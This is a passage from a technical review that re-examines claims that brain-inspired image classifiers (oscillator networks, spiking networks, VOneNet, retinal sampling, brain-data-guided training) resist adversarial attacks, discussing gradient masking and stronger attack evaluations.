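| ResNet-18 | 94.41% | 0.00% |
| Repeated convolution without oscillators | 93.46% | 0.00% |
| AKOrN, two-dimensional, convolution only | 88.91% | 58.91% |
| AKOrN, two-dimensional, convolution and attention | 91.23% | 51.56% |
| AKOrN, four-dimensional, convolution and attention | 93.51% | 0.00% |

The repeated convolution had the same kernel sizes, number of channels and learning rate as the convolutional AKOrN. Its robust accuracy was zero, which is further evidence that lateral recurrence alone gives no protection. Oscillation and random starting states don't seem to be enough either, since the same kind of attack reduced the four-dimensional AKOrN's accuracy to zero.

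Miyato and colleagues also removed elements of AKOrN and measured its accuracy on images with strong random noise of up to 64/255. That test doesn't show which elements matter under an adversarial attack.

Two observations suggest that AKOrN's gradients are at least partly informative. When the researchers raised the perturbation limit to 64/255, the attack changed images in ways that people could interpret, as attacks on adversarially trained networks tend to do. AKOrN's confidence on corrupted images also closely matched its accuracy, whereas a network with a saturated softmax would assign nearly full confidence to every answer. AKOrN is therefore unlikely to have the fault that invalidated the robustness claims for the saturated networks of 2017.

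Robustness to common corruptions is a poor guide to how these networks differ under attack. All five were between 81.5% and 86.4% accurate on corrupted images, and the four-dimensional AKOrN, which had no robust accuracy, did slightly better than the convolutional two-dimensional one.

### How oscillators could mislead an attacker

The projection step may make the network robust, or it may make the network's gradients unreliable. A short calculation shows how the second could happen. Take a two-dimensional unit with a constant pull and no rotation of its own, and let g be the strength of the pull multiplied by γ. If the unit is at an angle δ from the pull, the next angle is

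`δ' = δ - arctan(g*sin(δ))`

For small angles, this is roughly (1 − g)δ. With g at 0.5, each update halves the angle, so the unit settles in the direction of the pull. With g above 2, the unit overshoots and ends up further away on the other side.

Suppose g is 10 and the unit starts 1 degree to the left of the pull. It moves to 9 degrees on the right, then 48 on the left, then 34 on the right. If it starts 1 degree to the right, it ends 34 degrees on the left. An attacker who turns the pull by 2 degrees can therefore reverse the outcome after three updates, but the gradient is a poor guide to this reversal because it is accurate only over a tiny range. Without the projection step, the same pull would bring the unit to within a tenth of a degree in a single update, and nearby starting points would give nearly the same result.

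If AKOrN's units overshoot like this, removing the projection step should make the network easier to attack. But the calculation holds the pull constant, while in the network it changes as the neighbours turn. Measuring g in a trained AKOrN would show whether its units overshoot.

Overshooting can also happen in four dimensions, so it doesn't by itself explain why the four-dimensional network has no robustness. But the number of dimensions affects how many units are near a tipping point. A two-dimensional unit that points almost directly away from its pull can turn clockwise or anticlockwise, and a tiny change determines which. If the starting directions are random, about 5.6% of two-dimensional units start within 10 degrees of this tipping point, compared with 0.11% of four-dimensional units.

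Many small switches of this kind protected the k-winners-take-all networks until Tramèr and colleagues averaged over them. AKOrN's switches are less abrupt because its units turn smoothly. The switches matter only if the pulls are strong enough to drive nearby units far apart within a few updates, and nobody seems to have tested whether this happens.

### Oscillatory Predictive Learning

Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, kept the AKOrN architecture but changed how it learns. Their method, Oscillatory Predictive Learning (OPL), starts with 400 passes through the training images without labels. The network sees two altered versions of each image and learns to predict its representation of one from the other. A second copy of the network keeps a slowly updated running average of the first copy's weights. The researchers then train this second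 copy to classify the images for another 400 passes, without attacking it in either stage.

OPL's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 was 76.63%, averaged over five training runs with a standard deviation of 0.76 points. On CIFAR-100, it was 50.44%. The attack was AutoAttack's version for randomised models, with 20 random runs per gradient. If the CIFAR-10 figure were accurate, OPL would match or beat the best adversarially trained networks, which the researchers estimate take 358 times as much computation to train.

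The same predictive training did not help an ordinary network. A ResNet-50 kept 0.31% accuracy without it and 0.17% with it, while AKOrN kept 64.98% without it. The oscillators are therefore necessary for the effect, though it is still unclear what the effect is.

The oscillators' dimension mattered as much as it had for Miyato and colleagues. Going from two dimensions to four raised clean accuracy from 86.81% to 92.06%, but robust accuracy was 0.03%. The two-dimensional network doesn't seem to be robust because of its lower clean accuracy, since a four-dimensional network with less training on labels had 81.65% clean accuracy and only 4.01% accuracy under attack.

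Habibi and colleagues conjectured that two-dimensional oscillators are so tightly coupled that individual features can't follow an attack, whereas four dimensions leave room for features to follow it while the units still agree. Counting free values gives this conjecture limited support. With 128 channels, each position in the image has either 64 two-dimensional units with one free angle each, or 32 four-dimensional units with three free angles each, for a total of 64 or 96 free values. That difference seems small for a fall from 77% to almost nothing. The researchers acknowledged that they have no theory to predict which settings will be robust.

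### Why 76.63% is too high

The researchers ran several other attacks on OPL to look for gradient masking. All of these used the 8/255 limit:

| Attack | Accuracy of OPL |
|---|---|
| None | 86.81% |
| Square, which uses no gradients | 81.81% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 79.80% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 76.10% |
| AutoAttack for randomised models | 76.63% |
| Images made on a ResNet-50 | 70.59% |

Square did less damage than the white-box attacks, as expected if the gradients are useful. This is weak evidence that they are, though, because OPL's oscillators start in random directions, and this randomness could explain some of the gap by making Square less effective.

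Habibi and colleagues also took the steady fall in accuracy with more PGD steps as a sign that the gradients were informative. The fall does show that extra steps find more adversarial examples. But the neural ODE that Huang and colleagues tested also lost accuracy steadily with more steps, and its gradients turned out to be badly disturbed. OPL's accuracy still fell by 0.41 points between 50 and 100 steps, so the attack may not have converged.

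The transfer attack is the most damaging result. The researchers ran 100-step PGD on an ordinary ResNet-50, which has different weights and no oscillators, and then showed the images to OPL. These images fooled OPL more often than attacks that had full access to its gradients. The white-box attacks must therefore have missed many adversarial examples, and 70.59% is a better upper bound on robust accuracy than 76.63%.

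The L2 results show the same reversal. At a limit of 0.5, OPL kept 82.11% accuracy under 100-step white-box PGD and 78.52% on the ResNet-50's adversarial images. The reversal is unlikely to be an accident because it appears under two different limits.

Even 70.59% is probably too high, because the attacks may have fooled OPL on different images. AutoAttack fooled OPL on about 10% of the test images and the transfer attack on about 16%. Combined accuracy would be about 71% if the transfer attack fooled OPL on every image that AutoAttack did, and about 60% if the two attacks fooled it on entirely different images. The researchers could calculate the exact figure from results they already have.

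AKOrN without predictive training doesn't show the reversal: its accuracy was 64.98% under AutoAttack and 67.05% under the transfer attack. Predictive training added 11.65 points to the white-box result but only 3.54 to the transfer result, while clean accuracy rose by 1.82 points. Much of the apparent benefit of predictive training may come from making the white-box attack less effective.

Habibi and colleagues acknowledged this problem, writing that they don't treat the AutoAttack result as a "worst-case lower bound across all possible attacks" and that stronger adaptive attacks may reduce accuracy further. Yet their abstract leads with 76.63%, and they claim a 5.34-point advantage over the best earlier randomised defence, which had 71.29%. The transfer result alone removes that advantage, although the earlier defence's figure is also only an upper bound on its robust accuracy.

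Thermometer encoding showed the same reversal, and its robust accuracy fell much further once Athalye and colleagues repaired the gradient. The gap between the two attacks is smaller for OPL, and nobody knows whether a better gradient would lower its robust accuracy in a similar way.

### Which attacks would settle the question?

A version of OPL without randomness is the best place to start. In one of the researchers' additional runs, a two-dimensional network with fixed starting directions had 85.25% clean accuracy and 76.81% robust accuracy, about the same as the random version. Random starting directions therefore do not explain the high measured accuracy.

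According to the paper's appendix, the additional runs had the same evaluation as the main results, two APGD attacks that both depend on the network's gradient. A deterministic network doesn't need averaging over random runs, so an attacker could use the saved computation to run the full standard AutoAttack, including Square. Square's results would also be easier to interpret because its comparisons would no longer contain noise.

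For the random version, the attacker should average over more runs. AutoAttack used 20 runs per gradient and PGD only 5, while Croce and colleagues needed 200 to break one randomised image-cleaning defence. The attacker could also fix the oscillators' starting directions, attack the network with those directions, and test the attacked images with the same directions. If accuracy fell sharply, poor averaging would have hidden the weakness. If it stayed high, the attacker could concentrate on the oscillators' dynamics.

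To deal with overshooting units, the attacker could run the real network forwards but use a smoother backward pass, computing the gradient with a smaller γ or without the projection step. Leaving out the projection step is promising because, under a constant pull, units without it settle without overshooting. However, the network learned its weights with the step in place, so a gradient computed without it might be too inaccurate to help. The attacker could also average the gradient over slightly noisy copies of the image, as Tramèr and colleagues did for k-winners-take-all.

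Transfer attacks from models similar to the OPL network should be stronger than the one from a ResNet-50. Good candidates are the same network with a smaller γ, an AKOrN without predictive training, and a four-dimensional OPL network, whose gradients are clearly usable. The attacker could then start PGD on OPL from the transferred images rather than random points, and keep any image that already succeeds. With the ResNet-50's images, this combined attack would leave at most about 70.6% accuracy.

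The paper's appendix lists two runs with identical settings but robust accuracies of 75.85% and 30.13%. The five runs behind the main result varied far less, so chance seems unlikely to explain the gap. The list may omit a setting that differed, or it may contain an error. The attack may also have worked properly on only one of the two networks, in which case the network with 30.13% would be an excellent source of transfer images.

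No independent group appears to have published an attack on AKOrN or OPL. AKOrN's 58.91% accuracy is a serious result under a reasonable minimum test, but it needs confirmation. If two-dimensional oscillators kept even 50% accuracy under all these attacks, they would be the first clear case of a brain-inspired component replacing adversarial training on CIFAR-10.

### Spiking neurons and approximate gradients

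A spiking neuron builds up an internal potential from its inputs, sends a pulse when the potential crosses a threshold, and starts again. In a common version, the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, part of the potential leaks away at every time step:

`H(t) = 0.5*V(t-1) + input(t)`

H is the neuron's potential before it can fire, and V is its potential afterwards. If H is above 1, the neuron fires and V returns to 0. Otherwise, V equals H. With a constant input of 0.6, H is 0.6, then 0.9, then 1.05, so the neuron fires at the third step. Because each potential depends on earlier ones, an attacker has to unroll a spiking network through time even if it has no lateral or feedback connections.

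Because the pulse itself has no useful gradient, developers train spiking networks with a surrogate gradient, the slope of a smooth curve that stands in for the jump. In one typical choice, the slope is

`slope = 1.5 / (1 + (4.71*(H - 1))^2)`

This gives a slope of 1.5 at the threshold but only 0.065 at a potential of 0. Along a path through five neurons at a potential of 0, the slopes multiply to about one millionth. The developer chose this curve because it helps the network learn, but it may be a poor choice for an attack.

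*Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (2025) warns that attacking a network with the same surrogate used to train it can make the network look more robust than it is. It recommends an ensemble attack, which tries several surrogates on each image until one succeeds. It also tests networks against the Square attack with various query limits.

### A defence designed to mask gradients

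In *Adversarial Defense via Neural Oscillation inspired Gradient Masking*, Jiang and Zhang (2022) set out to mask gradients, whereas most developers try to show that their defence doesn't. They added random noise to the potentials of a spiking network during training, as a simple imitation of neural oscillation. After training, they made a copy with the same weights but with decoy neurons, in which a sine function replaced the noise. The two networks produced similar outputs but had very different gradients. In the main version of the defence, the noisy network classifies the images while the attacker computes gradients with the decoy neurons.

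The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 under five-step PGD at 8/255 for a spiking ResNet-18:

| Neurons in the network under attack | Neurons the attacker uses for gradients | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 5.8% |
| Noisy | Decoy | 66.8% |
| Noisy | Noisy | 21.7% |
| Decoy | Decoy | 57.1% |
| Decoy | Noisy | 19.2% |

The defence works only against attackers who don't account for its noisy neurons. An attacker who knows about them reduces accuracy from 66.8% to 21.7%, and even this attack was weak, with only five steps and no reported averaging over the noise.

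The decoy network is a clear example of gradient masking. It kept 57.1% accuracy when the attacker used the decoy's own gradients, but only 19.2% on adversarial images transferred from a network with the same weights and noisy neurons. Attacks using the decoy's gradients had missed adversarial examples that already existed. Transfer attacks from closely related networks would therefore be a very informative test of OPL.

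Jiang and Zhang attributed the decoy's apparent robustness to steep, unstable gradients. When they tried four decoy functions on another network, accuracy under the misdirected attack was 68.8% with the steepest and 22.7% with the flattest. They also compared their defence, at 71.1% under 20-step PGD, with adversarially trained networks at 48% to 56%. The comparison is unfair because the attacks on the adversarially trained networks used the correct gradients. Accuracy was also higher with 20 steps than with 5, a further sign that the decoy's gradients were misdirecting the attack.

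### Better attacks on spiking networks

Several recent papers attribute the apparent robustness of spiking networks to their gradients. *Quantifying How Training Gradient Sparsity Affect Spiking Neural Network Accuracy And Robustness* (2025) found that SEW-ResNets, a family of spiking networks, resisted attacks about as well as several leading defences without any added defence, but that the similar Spiking-ResNets did not. The paper links the difference to sparse gradients, which are zero for most pixels, and argues that sparsity limits what an attack can do.

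That argument holds for a true gradient, since an attacker gains nothing by changing a pixel that has no influence. But a spiking network's gradients are approximations, called surrogate gradients. A pixel can have a surrogate gradient of zero and still push a neuron over its threshold, so sparse gradients may only mean that the attacker can't tell which pixels matter.

The same question applies to *MPD-SGR* (2025), a defence that trains the network so that fewer membrane potentials lie in the range where the surrogate gradient is available. This could make the network more robust, because a neuron far from its threshold is harder to switch. It also removes gradient signal that an attacker using the same surrogate would follow, much as saturation did in Nayebi and Ganguli's networks. An attack with a wider surrogate would help separate the two effects.

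Other papers try to make the attacks more effective. *Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) adapts the surrogate to the neurons' potentials, so the gradient doesn't disappear when those potentials fall outside a fixed range. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Spiking Neural Networks Trained by Local Learning* (2025) studies networks that learn through random feedback weights instead of ordinary backpropagation. Attacks that compute gradients through these random weights could be ineffective, so the paper computes the gradients on a substitute spiking network.

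The broadest re-evaluation is *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness for Spiking Neural Networks*, by Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026). They analysed how strongly different surrogates make the gradient vanish and designed one with adaptive sharpness. Their attack succeeded substantially more often across network architectures, neuron models and forms of adversarial training. They concluded that earlier tests had "significantly overestimated" the robustness of current spiking networks, and their results show that this problem isn't limited to networks without a defence.

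### A recurrent spiking network with a visual-cortex front end

Weak tests are still common. *A Highly Robust Spiking Recurrent Neural Network Model Inspired by Biological Vision* (Chen, Huang and Han, 2026) combines spiking neurons with two other ideas from the visual brain. Fixed filters modelled on the primary visual cortex process the image first. The result then passes through three recurrent blocks representing later visual areas, each of which runs three times and feeds its output back into itself.

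Without adversarial training, the network kept 40.23% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under FGSM at 8/255, compared with 18.12% for a spiking VGG16. The attack's gradient passed through the neurons' firing rates. After adversarial training, the two networks kept 55.61% and 46.82%, so the advantage shrank from 22 points to 9. The network's clean accuracy was lower than the VGG16's in every comparison. Without adversarial training, it was 4.42 points lower on CIFAR-10 and 15.82 points lower on CIFAR-100.

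Chen and colleagues used single-step FGSM and PGD with only four steps of 2/255. A pixel can reach the 8/255 limit in four such steps only if it moves in the same direction every time, so the attack cannot correct a wrong step and still reach the limit. The researchers computed gradients both through the individual time steps and through the firing rates, which is better than relying on one method, but they did not report an ensemble of surrogates or a gradient-free attack.

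They suggested that the long recurrent path filters out adversarial changes but also loses useful features, which would explain the lower clean accuracy. Losing so much of the signal could also weaken the attacker's gradient. Neither the visual-cortex filters nor the recurrent blocks improved robust accuracy much when tested separately, but the combination did. So the result is not evidence that recurrence alone protects a spiking network, and the combination still needs to be tested with the newer attacks.

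## What was left when models of the eye and visual cortex were attacked again?

Several of the best-known brain-inspired defences involve little or no recurrence. Some put a model of the retina or the primary visual cortex in front of an ordinary classifier, and others train the classifier to respond to images as an animal's cortex does. Unlike most of the recurrent networks, several of these defences have faced attacks by other researchers. One group re-tested three in 2022, and another group, which had developed a rival defence, attacked two of those again in 2023.

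### VOneNet and its noise

In *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness*, Dapello, Marques and colleagues replaced the first block of a standard classifier with a fixed model of the primary visual cortex (V1) and called the result VOneNet. The block applies 512 Gabor filters, small patches of stripes that fade towards the edges. Each filter responds most to stripes of its own width and orientation. They drew the filters' properties from measurements of real neurons and never trained the filters.

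Half of the channels imitate simple cells, which pass on only positive responses. The other half imitate complex cells, each of which combines two filters whose stripes are a quarter of a cycle apart, so its response hardly depends on exactly where a stripe in the image falls.

The block then adds random noise during both training and use. A real neuron fires a different number of spikes each time an animal sees the same image, and the variance of that number roughly equals its mean. VOneNet's noise follows the same rule. The developers scaled the responses to average 0.324 spikes per image. At that level, the noise has a standard deviation of √0.324, or 0.57, which is nearly twice the response, so the later layers have to learn to combine many unreliable units.

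Noise this strong also makes a single gradient unreliable, so Dapello and colleagues averaged ten gradients at every PGD step and backpropagated each one through the block to the pixels. They used two perturbation limits under each of three norms. A VOneNet built on ResNet-50 averaged 51.1% robust accuracy, compared with 16.4% for the plain ResNet-50 and 52.3% for a ResNet-50 adversarially trained at 4/255. On clean images, the VOneNet scored 71.7%, the plain network 75.6% and the adversarially trained network 62.4%.

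These limits were very small. The two L-infinity limits were 1/255 and 0.25/255. At 0.25/255, no pixel value changes by more than a quarter of a level, so saving the image in an ordinary 256-level format would round every value back to the original. The average includes such weak attacks, which is why it shows a near tie with adversarial training despite the 25-point gap at 1/255.

To find out which parts of the block mattered, the developers removed or altered one at a time and retrained the network:

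| Part removed | Change in robust accuracy (points) | Change in clean accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | −30.6 | +2.6 |
| Complex cells | −4.5 | +0.8 |
| Filters with fine stripes | −3.8 | −4.7 |
| Simple cells | −2.0 | −2.1 |
| Filters with coarse stripes | −1.6 | +0.1 |
| Realistic mix of filter properties | +0.4 | −0.5 |

VOneNet gained 34.7 points over the plain ResNet-50, but lost 30.6 of those points (88%) without the noise. The noise works much better together with the Gabor filters than by itself. When the developers added the same noise to the first block of an ordinary ResNet-50, they got less than half of VOneNet's improvement on their combined score for attacks and corruptions.

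Noise can raise measured robustness by confusing the attacker or by forcing the later layers to learn more stable features during training. To separate these effects, Dapello and colleagues trained a VOneNet with noise, then turned the noise off for both the attack and the classification. More than half of the gain remained. Poor gradient averaging can't explain that part, because a network without noise gives exact gradients. It could explain some of the rest, since ten samples per step is few for a network this noisy.

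The developers of VOneNets originally simulated V1 because, across 30 networks, those that better predicted the responses of neurons in monkey V1 also kept more accuracy under very small attacks (r = 0.85). Their own ablations weaken the idea that resembling V1 makes a network robust. VOneNets with and without noise predicted V1 about equally well but differed by 30 points under attack, and replacing the realistic mix of filters with a uniform one did no harm. Dapello and colleagues acknowledged that the relationship between matching V1 and robustness is far from resolved.

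### Sampling an image like a retina

The human eye sees sharply only around the point it is looking at. In *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Adversarial Robustness*, Reddy, Pant and colleagues (2020) built two networks based on this fact. Their retinal network samples the image densely around a fixation point and sparsely further away, which enlarges the centre and squeezes the edges. Their cortical network takes four crops around the fixation point, from 40 to 240 pixels wide, resizes them all to 40 by 40, and processes each in a separate branch. Both networks process the image at five preset fixation points and average the class scores.

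Averaging over five views might help by itself, so the researchers compared both networks with an ordinary ResNet that averaged its scores over five plain crops. Most tests used a PGD attack with only five steps, each a third of the perturbation limit. At limits up to 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 5/255, the two networks scored 0 to 30 points higher than the better baseline, depending on the dataset and attack. At larger limits the gain disappeared. On CIFAR-10, every network without adversarial training scored about 0% at 0.05, or 13/255.

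The retinal network kept its accuracy on clean images, scoring 62.90% on ImageNet, compared with 61.28% for the network with plain crops. The cortical network scored 56.32%. The retinal network's gain in robustness depended on uneven sampling. When the researchers instead shrank the image evenly and enlarged it again, the network became less robust than the baseline. They speculated that uneven sampling makes a network rely on larger features.

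Reddy and colleagues checked for gradient masking more carefully than most developers did at the time. They computed the gradient through the sampling step, and the advantage over the baseline stayed about the same when they increased the number of PGD steps from 5 to 20. Transfer attacks from a standard ResNet and an attack that uses only the predicted label both reduced accuracy less than PGD did. Masking therefore seems unlikely to explain the whole gain. But these checks mostly compare PGD with weaker attacks, and a stronger white-box attack could still lower the accuracy.

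### A network that takes several glances

People also move their eyes. Choi, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Human Eyes Inspired Recurrent Neural Networks are More Robust Against Adversarial Noises*, combined retinal sampling with a recurrent network that chooses where to look. At each time step:

1. One convolutional network looks at a low-resolution version of the whole image and marks the places worth looking at.
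2. The model lowers the score of places it has already visited and draws the next fixation point at random from the rest, favouring high scores.
3. It blurs the image away from that point and resamples it unevenly into a retinal image of 64 by 64 pixels.
4. A second convolutional network extracts features from the retinal image, and a recurrent layer adds them to what it has kept from earlier glances.
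5. A classifier reads the recurrent layer and gives an answer.

The researchers used reinforcement learning to train the part of the network that chooses fixation points, rewarding each glance according to how much it reduced the classification error. They trained the network with four glances per image and gave it twelve when they attacked it.

The attack was thorough for its time. It ran PGD for 100 steps through all twelve glances, with EOT over 40 random runs per step. That comes to 48,000 glances for each image, so the researchers used only 1,000 test images from 100 ImageNet classes. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded in causing any wrong answer:

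| Network | Clean accuracy | Attack success at 0.5/255 | Attack success at 1.8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | 81.75% | 90.1% | 99.6% |
| Recurrent, whole image at every step | 83.12% | 94.4% | 99.9% |
| Glances at one crop | 75.14% | 64.4% | 97.9% |
| Glances at two crops | 81.21% | 51.0% | 96.7% |
| Glances with retinal sampling | 75.56% | 28.7% | 79.2% |

The second row is the most relevant to the claim about recurrence. That network processed the image repeatedly, attending to different parts without moving its gaze, and was slightly easier to fool than the feedforward one. The three glancing networks chose where to look in the same way and differed only in how they sampled the image, so the difference between 64.4% and 28.7% comes from the sampling. If the success rates count only images the network had classified correctly, the retinal version kept about 54% robust accuracy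 at 0.5/255 and 16% at 1.8/255.

Choi and colleagues attributed the effect to how retinal sampling distorts the image. When a network processes plain crops, moving the gaze only shifts the adversarial pattern, and a convolution responds to a shifted pattern in much the same way. With retinal sampling, moving the gaze also changes how the pattern is stretched and blurred, so a pattern that fools the network at one fixation point often fails at another.

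They also reported that targeted attacks on the retinal network succeeded less often as it took more glances, up to 24. The attack covered only the first twelve glances, so only those count as a test. The improvement within those twelve is more meaningful because the attack targeted the answers from every one of them.

PGD did much more damage than the gradient-free attack SPSA, which succeeded on only 5.4% of 100 images at 1.8/255. This suggests that PGD's gradients were useful. However, the model chooses its fixation points by a random draw, which has no ordinary gradient, so PGD probably couldn't find image changes that would move those points away from the object. SPSA could in principle find such changes, but the random fixations also make its estimates noisy. An attack on the network that chooses fixation points would test for this possible weakness directly.

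### Copying the mouse visual cortex

The remaining defence changes how a network learns and leaves its architecture alone. Li, Brendel and colleagues (2019), in *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines*, recorded about 8,000 neurons at a time in the primary visual cortex of mice that were looking at greyscale photographs. For each pair of photographs, the researchers measured how similar the two patterns of activity were, on a scale from −1 to 1. They then trained a ResNet-18 to classify greyscale CIFAR-10 images and, at the same time, to treat the same pairs of photographs as similar:

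`loss = classification loss + α * (arctanh(network similarity) - arctanh(mouse similarity))^2`

The constant α sets how much the mouse data count. The arctanh function stretches the scale near −1 and 1, so errors matter more for pairs that produce nearly identical or opposite responses in the mouse cortex. If the mouse similarity is 0.9 and the network's is 0.6, the penalty is 0.61. If the similarities are 0.3 and 0, the gap is the same but the penalty is only 0.10.

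Neurons respond so variably that one viewing of a photograph gives a poor estimate of similarity, and the mice saw most of the photographs only once. The researchers therefore trained a small convolutional network to predict the neurons' responses and used its predictions in place of the recordings, so the classifier was copying another artificial network that had been fitted to a mouse brain. When they used the raw recordings, most of the benefit disappeared.

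At the highest level of Gaussian noise, the mouse-guided network was about 50% accurate and an ordinary one about 20%. Shuffled similarities, or similarities from another image classifier, helped less. For the adversarial test, Li and colleagues looked for the smallest change that fooled the network on each of 1,000 images, and reported that the median improved.

### The 2022 re-test

The four developers had each measured robustness differently. Machiraju and colleagues attacked the retinal network, the mouse-guided network, VOneNet and CNN-F (the network with generative feedback) with APGD at 0.25/255, 1/255, 4/255 and 8/255, following the advice of Athalye and colleagues on unreliable gradients. They tested VOneNet on ImageNet and the others on CIFAR-10. They compared each network with three versions of its own base network: one with ordinary training and two with adversarial training,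 at 4/255 and 8/255.

Robust accuracy was at least 3% lower than the developers had reported, most notably for CNN-F. The models still outperformed ordinary networks, but only when the perturbation limit was small. The developers of the retinal network had found much the same for their own model. The new attack was better than most of the original ones, so this remaining advantage is better tested than before.

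The re-test can't support a more precise conclusion. Machiraju and colleagues presented the robust accuracies only as a bar chart and didn't say whether the 3% difference was in percentage points or at which limit it occurred. They also didn't report how many random runs they averaged for VOneNet, and didn't run the full AutoAttack or any gradient-free attack.

The re-test probably used a different CNN-F from the adversarially trained one, perhaps one trained without adversarial images. The adversarially trained CNN-F classified about 79% to 80% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly in its developers' tests, whereas the re-tested model classified 91.7% correctly after a change in brightness, which should have made the task harder. If the models were different, some of the drop from the original figures may reflect that difference, and the developers' 48.9% for the adversarially trained version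 still needs an independent test.

Machiraju and colleagues also claimed that bio-inspired models beat adversarially trained ones on common corruptions such as blur and fog. Their average accuracies over 15 corruptions give this only partial support:

| Model | Ordinary base network | Adversarially trained at 4/255 | Adversarially trained at 8/255 | Bio-inspired model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal sampling | 66.9% | 75.4% | 68.1% | 75.5% |
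| Mouse-guided | 72.3% | 80.0% | 74.8% | 70.6% |
| CNN-F | 67.5% | 76.9% | 73.4% | 77.9% |
| VOneNet | 38.1% | 31.1% | 23.2% | 38.2% |

Only VOneNet clearly beat both adversarially trained versions, but it did no better than its ordinary base network. The mouse-guided network did worse than all three of its comparison networks. The evidence is strongest for CNN-F, especially on images with reduced contrast, where it scored 90.1% and its base network scored 59.9%.

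### How far behind adversarial training?

A year later, Shah and Raj (2023), in *Training on Foveated Images Improves Robustness to Adversarial Attacks*, attacked VOneNet and retinal sampling again and published the numbers. They had their own method to promote, called R-Blur, which blurs the image and removes colour away from the fixation point. All the networks had the same kind of backbone, a widened ResNet-18. The attack was APGD with 25 steps, and the largest L-infinity limit was about 2/255. These are the results on ImageNet, with robust accuracy averaged over several limits:

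| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on common corruptions | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ResNet | 70.3% | 33.6% | 0.1% |
| Average over five distorted copies | 68.3% | 30.8% | 2.0% |
| Retinal sampling | 67.7% | 32.5% | 2.2% |
| VOneNet | 68.7% | 35.8% | 11.9% |
| R-Blur | 60.5% | 39.0% | 17.2% |
| Adversarial training | 61.3% | 34.2% | 43.5% |

On ImageNet, retinal sampling was barely more robust than a control that rotates, shifts and shears the image in five fixed ways and averages the results, so almost none of its gain remained. VOneNet kept a real advantage over the plain network, but its robust accuracy was about a quarter of what adversarial training achieved. It was also far below the 51.1% that Dapello and colleagues had measured, mainly because the perturbation limits were larger. Shah and Raj's smallest L-infinity limit was about 0.5/255, twice the smaller one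 in the original test. Their backbone was also smaller than a ResNet-50, which may have lowered VOneNet's accuracy.

Shah and Raj developed a competing method, R-Blur, so they had little reason to look for the best settings for VOneNet. But a poorly tuned attack on VOneNet would have made it look better, and adversarial training also beat R-Blur by 26 points. R-Blur, too, depends on noise: when they removed its parts one by one, removing the noise added during training did the most harm, followed by removing the uneven blur. Noise during training therefore plays a large part in the two most robust of these biological front ends, and it is easy to add without any model of the eye.

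Shah and Raj supported R-Blur's results with a certificate, a statistical guarantee that no change to an image up to a given L2 length alters the answer. The certified accuracy was close to the accuracy under attack, but this is weaker evidence than it would normally be, because the certificate applies to a majority vote over 100,000 noisy copies of each image, while APGD attacked the network's ordinary answer. They also computed the certificate for only 200 images per dataset.

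The adversarially trained network in this comparison was far from the best available, because it was small and its developers used a fast, low-compute form of adversarial training. The best adversarially trained networks probably keep around 75% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, about what OPL's developers reported for their oscillator network. None of the networks in this section has come close to that.

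Adversarial training still has drawbacks. In Shah and Raj's tests, it lowered clean accuracy by 9 points and hardly improved accuracy on common corruptions. VOneNet lost less than 2 points on clean images. Dapello and colleagues suggested combining VOneNet's front end with adversarial training, which would be a better use of the front end than substituting it for adversarial training.

### Does the brain data itself matter?

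Since the mouse experiment, researchers have tried to find out what a network gains from brain recordings. Attias, Pehlevan and Obeid (2024), in *Pixel-Based Similarities as an Alternative to Neural Data*, noticed that the mouse similarities correlated closely with the pixel-by-pixel similarity of the photographs (r = 0.83). They replaced the mouse data with a rough version of this much simpler measure. Pairs with a similarity above 0.8 got a target of nearly 1, pairs below −0.8 got nearly −1, and all others got 0.

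A network trained on these targets was as robust as the mouse-guided one to Gaussian noise, a transfer attack, and the Boundary Attack, which starts from a heavily altered image and works back towards the original. So the gains in these tests don't require anything specific to a mouse's brain. Training on the targets makes the network respond similarly to images that differ only slightly, which plausibly explains why it resists small changes.

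The attacks were weak, however. The transfer attack took a single step, and the Boundary Attack had only 50 steps in most tests. Neither network gained any robustness against SimBA, a simple attack that changes one pixel or frequency component at a time and keeps every change that lowers the model's confidence. Attias and colleagues ran no white-box attack. Their SimBA result and the re-test by Machiraju and colleagues can both be right if the mouse-guided training protects only against very small changes to the image.

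Training networks on human brain recordings has given similarly small gains in robustness. Guo, Choksi and colleagues (2024), in *Limited but consistent gains in adversarial robustness by co-training object recognition models*, used EEG, which measures electrical activity through the scalp. (This isn't the group that attacked monkeys' neurons.) The recordings came from ten people who had looked at more than 16,000 photographs of objects. The researchers trained versions of ResNet-50 to classify these photographs and predict the EEG at the same time. They trained one network for each combination of 24 architectures, ten people and three random starts, 720 in all.

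Every architecture listed gained a little robustness on average. The best gained 4.4 points under L-infinity PGD and 8.0 under L2 PGD, and one of the simplest gained 1.2 and 1.9. These figures are averages over many perturbation limits, most of them tiny. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, seven of the ten L-infinity limits were at or below about 0.26/255. The L-infinity attack took 40 steps, each a thirtieth of the limit, which left little room to reverse steps in the wrong direction.

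Networks that predicted the EEG better also tended to be more robust, with correlations between 0.53 and 0.61, which suggests the content of the recordings matters. But training on shuffled or random signals also improved robustness somewhat, though less than real EEG did, so part of the gain comes from having to predict a second signal, whatever its content. Guo and colleagues said the effect was modest and the benefit of shuffled data needs an explanation.

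One popular explanation is that brain data makes networks rely less on fine detail. Machiraju and colleagues had proposed something similar, attributing the robustness of their four models to a mix of coarse and medium-scale information, and Attias and colleagues found that their training protected mainly against fine-grained changes. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested the explanation in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, using networks trained to match brain scans of people looking at photographs. Networks guided by later visual areas were more robust than those guided by earlier ones, and in this case shuffled data gave no such benefit.

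The researchers first attacked each network and measured how coarse or fine the successful changes were. The more robust a network was, the more its adversarial changes concentrated in a medium band of 28 to 56 cycles per image, which people depend on to recognise objects. The rank correlation was 0.98. Robustness also correlated strongly, at 0.87, with the concentration of changes in very coarse patterns below 3.5 cycles per image.

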